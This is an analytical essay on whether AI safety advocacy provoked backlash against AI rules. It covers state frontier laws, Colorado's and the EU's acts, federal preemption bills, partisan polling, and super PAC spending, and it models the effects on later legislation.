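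Colorado weakened its original AI act mostly because of federal deregulation and flaws in the act itself. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) calls the new version "narrower and more practical" than the original. Governor Jared Polis supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. But the original act also provoked a lawsuit from xAI, so a donor who had paid for the campaign behind it should count some of the weakening as a result of opposition to the act. Campaigns about catastrophic risk probably had little to do with the weakening.

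### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its "high-risk" duties cover AI used for purposes such as hiring and credit, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delays are sixteen and twelve months, respectively.

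The Omnibus did not postpone the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are the closest European equivalent of the American frontier laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their global turnover, as The Next Web reported that month.

General deregulation is a better explanation for the delay than a reaction to AI safety advocacy. The Commission proposed the Omnibus as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, but if they had been reacting mainly to campaigns about catastrophic risk, the duties on general-purpose models would have been the obvious ones to postpone.

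### Attempts at federal preemption

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. By November, Republicans were seeking support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They failed to get it into the annual defence bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on December 11, 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's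 *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold money, but it cannot cancel a state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still treated court rulings on the task force's challenges and the commission's theory as an open question.

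The bills of 2026 offered federal duties in exchange for limits on the states. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before he reached agreement with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that their June draft, the Great American AI Act, combined a three-year preemption clause with federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers.

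In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause is aimed at existing laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

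The bill would also go further than the California and New York laws in some respects. Large developers would need an annual independent audit and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might survive, since they don't clearly fall within any of the three areas.

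Neither chamber had passed a bill of this kind by the autumn. House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

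### Prospects after January 2027

Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. In November, Trahan's office called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stay in force if it protected people more than the federal act did. According to Broadband Breakfast, one difficulty is that somebody would have to decide which state laws meet that test.

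A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard now looks unlikely. A compromise is more plausible, but it would need Trump's signature and some Republican votes in the Senate, unless the Senate changed its rules. A federal minimum that left stronger state laws in place would give Republicans little of the uniformity they want, so they may insist on overriding those laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

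AI safety laws cannot have provoked the first attempt at preemption, because the House passed the moratorium before any state had enacted a frontier law. SB 1047 may have contributed, but so may Colorado's act and hundreds of other state bills. The FRONTIER Act is a much clearer response to frontier laws, since its sponsor names them. But it would also apply many of their requirements nationwide, which supporters of those laws might reasonably count as a success.

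### Classifying the outcomes

The table gives a judgement on whether opposition provoked by AI safety advocacy is the best explanation for each outcome.

| Rule | Outcome by December 2026 | Best explained by opposition to AI safety advocacy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Repeal | No | A new president cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once |
| California's SB 1047 | Never adopted | Probably | Companies and investors campaigned against it, though Newsom also disliked its design |
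| California's SB 53 | Survival | No loss to explain | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weakening, then survival | Partly | Lobbying, vague drafting and the wish to match California all contributed |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Survival | No loss to explain | Adopted in 2026 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Delay and weakening | No | It concerned discrimination, and its governor and the federal government both wanted less regulation |
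| EU duties for high-risk AI | Delay | No | Standards were late and the EU was cutting regulation generally |
| State AI laws as a group | Preemption attempted, not achieved | Partly | The first attempt came before any frontier law, but the FRONTIER Act targets three of them |

The strongest evidence of backlash therefore comes from a bill that never became law. For adopted rules, this record gives little reason to assign a high value to *b*, the share of a rule's value lost to induced opposition. Zero isn't justified either, because the frontier laws are so new and the most serious threat to them is still pending.

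### Why preemption differs from repeal

If one state repeals its law, other states' laws stay in force, and a later legislature can pass the law again. Federal preemption can remove every state's law at once and stop states from replacing them until Congress lifts the preemption or it expires. An analyst who assumes that each law's survival is independent of the others' will therefore underestimate the chance of losing them all.

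Suppose two states have frontier laws, each worth 100. A federal bill that would override both has a 30% chance of passing. If it fails, each state has a separate 10% chance of repealing its own law. Each law therefore has a 63% chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.9). The table compares these laws with two that have the same 63% chance but no common threat.

| Outcome | Separate threats only | One federal bill threatens both |
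|---|---|---|
| Both laws survive | 39.7% | 56.7% |
| Only one survives | 46.6% | 12.6% |
| Neither survives | 13.7% | 30.7% |

The expected number of surviving laws is 1.26 in both columns, so the common threat makes no difference if the laws' values simply add together. It matters a great deal if one law achieves most of what two would. That could be true of frontier laws, because a developer that publishes a safety framework for California has in effect published it for everyone. In that case, the second law is mainly insurance against losing the first. It raises the chance that at least one law survives from 63% to 86% if the threats are separate, but only to 69% if the federal bill threatens both.

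The common threat also makes provoking opponents more harmful. Suppose the second state's win raises the federal bill's chance of passing from 30% to 35%. Each law's chance of survival then falls from 63% to 58.5%, so if their values add together, the expected loss is 4.5 on each law, or 9 in total. An analyst who looks only at the second law will count only half of that loss. In the formula, the loss to the second law belongs in *b* and the loss to the first in *w*, the damage a win does to other rules. If ten states already had such laws, their total loss would be 45, ten times the loss to the new law.

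These figures are for a federal act that puts nothing in place of the state laws. If the act replaced two state laws, together worth 200, with a national rule worth 150, preemption would reduce the total value by 50. A national rule worth 250 would instead raise it by 50, and part of that gain would count towards the value of a state win that made the federal act more likely.

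## Party gaps in polls on AI as a warning sign

A federal override can undo several AI laws at once, and so can a change of government if AI safety has become one party's cause. The other party can then please its supporters by repealing any rule in the area, whatever the rule does, as happened with Australia's carbon price.

The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the same poll question. A widening gap could be an early sign of such losses, because new polls come out every month while a repeal can take years. But polls on AI measure at least four things: how worried people are, which rules they support, whether they trust the government to regulate, and what they think of AI companies. The party gap differs in size and even direction across these four. Support for specific rules is the most relevant to whether a law would survive.

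### Concern about AI

In June 2025 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In 2023 the figures were 59% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats, so the agreement may have been temporary, reached as Republican concern fell and Democratic concern rose.

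The national average did not show this shift. It was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Democrats now seem to be the more worried party. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found a gap of 12 points in October, with 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans more anxious than hopeful. Neither question matches Pew's, so these results don't show that the gap has grown from 1 point to 22.

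Concern about AI is also a poor guide to which policies people want. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead.

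### Trust in government and views of companies

Trust in the government to regulate AI seems to depend mainly on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, this had changed to 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults.

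Democrats now trust the government less than Republicans do on AI, but they also want more regulation, so an analyst who treated distrust as opposition to regulation would misjudge which party is more opposed. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, Anderson and Bishop found that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, while 54% trusted the European Union. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. These numbers could reverse again under a Democratic president even if nobody changed their views on any specific rule.

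Views of AI companies have also divided by party. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris ranking was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Pew Research Center found a similar change. In 2024, about 60% of each party lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans did.

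The gap over Anthropic, which has fought the Trump administration over military uses of its models, was only 1 point in the same ranking, so voters do distinguish between AI companies. The wider gap over OpenAI still matters because companies that want a law repealed need politicians to support them, which is easier for politicians whose party's voters like the companies.

### Support for rules, and how wording changes it

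Several 2026 polls asked about AI rules in different ways. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) covers 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which argues for public oversight of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) covers 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March, and *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed in mid-September. The table adds the October result from Navigator Research.

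| What people said | Poll date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation | May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | June | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| There should be more regulation of AI | October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
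| The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Most Republicans favoured regulation in every row that didn't name a politician. The gap is smallest where the alternative is "innovation", which few people in either party put ahead of safety. It is larger for "too little", probably because people's answers partly reflect their view of the current administration. When a question names Trump, the answers depend mostly on what people think of him. Even so, the 65-point gap in the last row was the smallest of the eight policy areas that the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested.

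Sampling error is a further problem, because each party makes up only part of a sample. The June survey had a margin of error of 4.2 points. If about 375 of its respondents belonged to each party, the margin on the gap between them would be roughly 9 points, so the true gap could be from 3 to 21 points. The gap would have to change by more than about 12 points from one such poll to the next to clearly exceed sampling noise.

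Polls by advocacy groups need particular care. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of likely voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and only 6% preferred "no regulation". Hardly anyone in the debate wants no regulation at all, so the result is little help in predicting support for a particular law. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* shows how much difference wording can make within a single poll. In it, 78% of Republicans agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but 50% opposed putting the moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill, with 31% in favour.

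The choice of questions can also hide a party gap. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports widespread agreement between the parties on AI and many other subjects. But the researchers chose policies that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the results can't show how large the gap is on AI rules in general.

Rules that involve other countries divide the parties more than domestic rules do. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A campaign for an international ban on superintelligence, like ControlAI's, therefore starts with a wider party gap than a campaign for incident reporting. But an international rule can win support from both parties. In a University of Maryland survey,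 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after reading arguments on both sides.

### How the party gap on climate grew

Climate change is the obvious precedent for an issue becoming partisan. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap examined ten years of Gallup polls in a 2011 article. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 41.

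If the gap grew steadily, it passed 25 points in about 2005, which would have given several years' warning of the party split in Congress. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, still supported the kind of emissions cap in the Waxman-Markey bill. A year later only eight House Republicans voted for the bill. Federal policy has since changed with the party in power. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again in Trump's second term.

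State laws were much more stable. Few of the states with renewable energy standards ended them, even though the national gap between the parties had become very wide. A party can reverse a law only where it holds power, and many of these states never had a government that wanted to. A national gap should therefore raise the assumed risk of reversal more for a federal rule, or for a law in a state where control often switches between parties, than for a law in California.

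Climate is also a single case, and people remember it because the gap became so large. Before treating a 25-point gap as a reliable warning, analysts would need to know how often gaps of that size narrowed again or did no harm.

Research on climate opinion suggests that politicians moved before voters did. McCright and Dunlap thought voters had followed party leaders who were already divided. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with polls and argued instead that Republican voters were reacting against Democratic politicians, whose statements were common in climate coverage and preceded increases in Republican scepticism.

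If Merkley and Stecula are right, strong support from one party's leaders can itself provoke opposition in the other. That would give AI safety advocates a reason to be careful about how closely they work with the new Democratic majority in Congress. It would also suggest that politicians' positions could give an earlier warning than polls of voters.

### Whether politicians have already divided over AI

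In 2025, leaders in both parties opposed blocking state AI laws. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a moratorium on those laws, and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against it, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. By mid-2026, Congress was more divided by party. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* called the results "strikingly partisan".

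Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff offer an explanation for this kind of change in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators and did case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Cooperation between the parties was common because neither had an established position on AI. It became harder as AI bills became tied to subjects the parties already fought over, companies coordinated their lobbying, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, so the case studies are probably better evidence.

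That pattern is awkward for advocates because it suggests that early agreement on modest rules may not extend to ambitious ones. A transparency law could attract votes from both parties, but a later bill that requires audits or limits computing power could split them.

Voters don't yet associate the issue firmly with either party. In a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40% on handling AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. The AP-NORC poll let people say they trusted neither party, and 39% did. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better on AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

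### Experiments on party cues

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand, which voters may use instead of studying the issue themselves. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025) summarises earlier research finding that cues tend to work best when an issue is complex or people know little about it. Frontier AI laws meet both conditions, so support for them could be less secure than the polls suggest.

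A good test would be to tell some people that Democrats support a particular AI rule, tell others that Republicans do, and compare how many in each group support it. Ma and Miles (2025) did something similar with an imaginary trade agreement. People were significantly less likely to support it after learning that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

The closest experiment on AI rules was about candidates instead. Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position would make people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children, and Harris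 voters favoured Democrats who did. Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were strongly against them.

The experiment suggests that Republican politicians can support some AI rules without losing their base. It doesn't show whether Republican voters would abandon a rule because Democrats supported it. Liability for harm to children is also an unusually popular cause, so the result may not extend to catastrophic-risk laws. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested how telling people about deceptive uses of AI by one party's candidates affected their views on regulation. Like the first experiment, it didn't vary which party supported a rule.

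Trump opposes AI regulation, which could lead Republicans to oppose it too, but many may not have noticed his position. In *Trump and AI*, only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Their continued support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that they wouldn't follow him. The party gap could widen quickly if he drew more attention to a fight over a particular bill.

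Politicians could also use existing disagreements about the economy. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who expected AI to replace workers tended to want restrictions, while optimists preferred retraining, and these beliefs matched existing party loyalties. If voters came to see an AI safety law as a jobs measure, it could divide them along the same lines.

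### When a gap should change the estimate

An analyst should raise the assumed loss only for a party gap in support for specific rules, measured with the same poll wording each time. The gap in trust reverses when the other party wins the presidency, and the gap in concern about AI doesn't show what people want the government to do. A growing gap in views of AI companies is at most supporting evidence.

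Any threshold is a judgement, since nobody has tested how well party gaps predict the repeal of AI laws. A reasonable threshold is a gap of at least 25 points, with support below 50% in one party, lasting for two years that include a national election. Twenty-five points is about twice the gap in the June and October polls. The two-year condition guards against sampling error and shifts that only reflect who is in office.

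The 50% condition matters because a 25-point gap can occur whether or not most Republicans support a rule. If 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans support it, a Republican government that repeals it goes against most of its own voters. If the figures are 65% and 40%, repeal may be popular with those voters.

By this standard, the polls don't yet justify a higher assumed loss. About 61–64% of Republicans supported more regulation or formal review of models, and the gaps between the parties were 12 and 13 points. The 24-point gap in the Annenberg poll comes close to meeting the standard, but it partly measures opinions of the administration. All of these polls predate the November elections, so they can't show whether the Democrats' victory has changed anything.

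If the gap did cross the threshold, the size of the adjustment would depend on when the hostile party might take power. Suppose that party has a 50% chance of taking power halfway through a rule's useful life, and that the partisan split makes it 20 percentage points more likely to reverse the rule. Half the rule's value remains at that point, so the added loss is 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.05 of V, the rule's full value. The 20 points is a guess for a highly partisan issue. Among ordinary executive orders, a change of party raised the chance of revocation by only about 4.5 points, which would make the added loss about 0.01 of V.

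Only the part of the split that the win caused belongs in *b*, the share of the rule's value lost to induced opposition. The rest lowers *s*, the share that survives ordinary opposition. If the win in the invented example caused a quarter of the split, *b* would rise from 0.10 to 0.1125 and *s* would fall from 0.80 to 0.7625. Before counting any effect on later laws, the campaign's value would fall from 3.5 to 3.25. The damage to those laws could be greater, because voters would associate them with the same party.

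A small party gap in the polls does not justify lowering the assumed loss, because a party's leaders can act against a law before their voters turn against it. The House passed the moratorium even though more Republican voters opposed it than supported it. If nearly all of one party in Congress voted against a frontier safety bill, that would justify raising the assumed loss without waiting two years for the polls.

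## The effect of backlash on later AI legislation

A fight over one AI law can make legislators more or less willing to pass the next. In the formula, *w* is how much a win lowers the chances of later laws, and *a* is how much the attempt lowers them. The evidence since 2025 doesn't establish whether either is positive. White House pressure appears to have stopped or narrowed frontier AI bills in three Republican states, but the industry's attacks on its critics have brought money and attention to supporters of regulation.

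### Fear of being the next target

Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores is the best-known attempt at deterrence. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that a caller told him in November 2025 that the committee would spend "millions" against him, and that three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post recommending donations, his campaign said the committee's founders had publicly stated they wanted to "make an example" of him. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the committee's message to other politicians was that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

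Backlash can deter many potential sponsors without preventing a bill from being introduced, because a bill needs only one sponsor. Suppose ten legislators each have a 20% chance of sponsoring a frontier AI bill, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If backlash elsewhere halves each legislator's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one sponsor falls to 65%. The damage is greater if only one or two legislators know the subject well enough to write a bill, or if fear of backlash also reduces votes for the bill.

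Leading the Future's other spending makes the threat less convincing. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee has mostly supported candidates rather than attacked them, and that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. State legislators may still worry, since even a small part of what it spent on Bores would be a very large sum in most of their races. The committee can also influence them with rewards. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that it has endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures.

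### White House pressure on Republican states

The clearest evidence of deterrence involves the White House rather than a super PAC. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored HB 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. A House committee passed it unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, called the bill "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without suggesting changes that would make it acceptable. The Utah House's Republican majority leader then set the bill aside during a floor debate, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026).

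In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described similar pressure in Nebraska and Tennessee. Bills in both states originally resembled the California and New York laws, but legislators narrowed them to chatbots. The Tennessee sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion after a phone call that morning.

It isn't obvious that an estimate should count these losses against earlier safety wins. President Trump's adviser David Sacks had criticised California's SB 53 as part of a patchwork of state rules, so the law may have alerted the White House to bills like Fiefia's. But SB 53 may also have been the model for Fiefia's bill. If SB 53 raised the chance of a frontier law in Utah from 2% to 30%, and the reaction then cut it to 5%, advocates in Utah were still slightly better off than without SB 53. An analyst who counted only the fall from 30% to 5%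 would give *w* the wrong sign.

The pressure also provoked a reaction within the party. In March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease it, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The White House had stopped Fiefia's bill, but Axios reported that he criticised AI super PAC money during his state Senate campaign, won his primary in June and promised to keep working on AI.

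### Opponents and allies that outlast a fight

An opposition group that already has staff and donors can fight the next bill more cheaply than the first. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that Leading the Future copied, spent $154.5 million on the 2026 elections, more than in 2024. However, White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* that much of such a committee's influence comes from legislators' fear of it, which fades when its candidates lose. About half of Fairshake's money backed losing candidates. Fairshake had claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat, but he then won a Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

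Leading the Future may already be weaker. It reported no new donations between July and September 2026, and one of its donors, the investor Ron Conway, regretted donating, according to Hashim and Irwin. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after the company's employees objected. Hashim and Irwin expect the committee to regroup for 2028 with a more partisan plan. A smaller but more partisan committee could still do more harm to later laws if it helped make AI safety one party's cause.

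Advocates can also make commitments that get in the way of later laws. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that this happened when they helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Their allies included labour unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never accept federal preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed such an exchange in June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that politicians who care about safety but are willing to compromise will conclude that safety groups will attack them for proposing anything new, in which case supporters of regulation, as well as its opponents, would be deterring sponsors.

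The advocates' best answer is that waiting has led to better proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged July's revised bill better than the June draft, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass something stronger still. Leicht also thought the June draft was unlikely to pass anyway. But waiting could turn out badly if dangerous systems arrive before a better law passes.

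Leicht has a similar concern about money. If most safety donations go through a few organisations, opponents can easily attack them as a single group, often while spending a fraction of what the safety side does. Leicht also reports that heavy spending on races like Bores's has led congressional leaders to advise members against taking any position on AI. Leicht proposes having more separate groups with different politics. Supporters of concentrating donations reply that Democrats will lead on regulation and can't win without labour and child-safety groups, so one well-funded organisation allied with those groups is the realistic choice. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks they overestimate what more money can do in a contested race.

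Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would be even harder to redirect, because movements hold together around fixed demands while useful AI policies change with the technology. A movement built around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now have an unworkable demand. People who joined because of jobs or the environment might also take over the movement. If opponents could show that safety donors had paid to create it, they could dismiss genuine public support as manufactured. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular constituencies, such as young people or artists.

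Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gives the best reply in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, arguing that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape what it passes. On this view, safety advocates who avoid mass politics will find their concerns left out. McCoy is probably right that a broad movement makes some AI law more likely, but this doesn't answer Leicht's worry that the law would deal with jobs, children or data centres and do little about catastrophic risk. An analyst should therefore estimate the movement's effect separately for each kind of law.

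### How attacks can help the next bill

Public First began as a response to Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, announced it in November 2025 with an initial goal of $50 million. Carson told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to know they could discuss AI policy without fearing that the "Death Star" would destroy them.

Daniel Eth had expected the AI industry to dominate AI policy roughly as the crypto industry dominated crypto policy. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, he explains why the new group, Public First, changed that forecast. When only opponents of regulation have money, candidates must choose between donors and voters, who mostly want regulation. Once supporters of regulation also have money, candidates can side with voters and still find donors.

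Eth argues that the safety side doesn't have to match its opponents' spending, because each additional dollar buys less influence than the one before. If influence grew with the square root of spending, for example, a group with half as much money would have 71% as much influence. Eth also thinks that a rich safety group would surprise politicians more than a rich industry group, since politicians already know that AI companies can afford to spend heavily, and that a public fight between the two would make voters care more about AI, giving politicians another reason to follow voters' views.

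Later events have supported the part of this argument about donors. Public First raised more than its goal, and the attack on Bores brought in people from outside the usual safety groups. Wimbish reported in The American Prospect that progressive groups were funding a new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to counter the industry's attack. It began by spending $250,000 on advertisements supporting Bores. By mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported, according to Hashim and Irwin. Jenkins reports that in July Public First also announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress. This money gives members of Trump's party some protection if they support AI safety.

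The effect on voters is less certain. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, but safety groups' spending also helped him. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Few politicians will fear losing their seats over an issue that ranks so low.

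Leicht would reply to Eth that publicity can lead candidates to avoid AI, which suits anyone who wants Congress to do nothing. But staying out of the Bores race was also a risk, because Leading the Future might then have gained a reputation for ending its critics' careers. Leicht acknowledges that political operatives defend the spending on those grounds.

### Testing the effect against the record

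If fear of attack had deterred many legislators, states should have passed fewer AI laws after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* provides a baseline, since most legislatures had finished their main work for the year before the launch. It counts 634 AI bills and 99 new laws in 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025.

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) counts 109 new AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states with a new AI law fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Legislative calendars could explain up to four of the ten-state drop, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years.

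Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain some of the rest but found no clear pattern in which states held back. Among states where one party controlled both the governorship and the legislature, 61% of Republican states and 69% of Democratic ones had passed an AI law. States without new laws had more of the broadband money that the federal government had threatened to withhold, averaging $921 million compared with $742 million for states with new laws. But that was because California had not yet acted, and counting it among the states with new laws reverses the comparison. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom had signed several AI bills by mid-September.

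These totals don't show that the laws' subjects changed. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, whereas only two states passed any in 2025. Trump's December order exempted child-safety laws from preemption, which may have encouraged legislators to choose that subject, although Brennen expected it to be popular anyway. California and New York passed frontier laws in 2025, but only Illinois followed in 2026. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

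The outcomes of state AI bills fit White House pressure better than fear of the super PAC Leading the Future. The frontier AI bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee failed or were narrowed in Republican states, where the president has most influence. The super PAC's one big attack was on a Democrat, yet Illinois, a Democratic state, passed its law after that attack began and went further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a consistent national approach, expects states to continue legislating in 2027 (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

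So few legislators have faced an attack that their later behaviour shows little. Fiefia intends to continue, while the sponsors in Nebraska and Tennessee accepted narrower bills. Scott Wiener returned with SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047, but that was before Leading the Future existed. A better test would be to follow everyone who sponsored or co-sponsored a frontier bill in 2025 and count how many sponsor another in 2027, with sponsors of other technology bills as a comparison group. This would still miss legislators who were too afraid to sponsor a first bill.

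Hashim expects the industry's poor election results to make members of Congress less afraid of its super PACs. This can't be tested until the newly elected members take office in January. Even if Congress then passes a strong law, the simplest explanation will be the large Democratic majority. Comparing the votes of members whom Leading the Future supported with those of similar members whom it didn't would be more informative.

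### Estimating *w* and *a*

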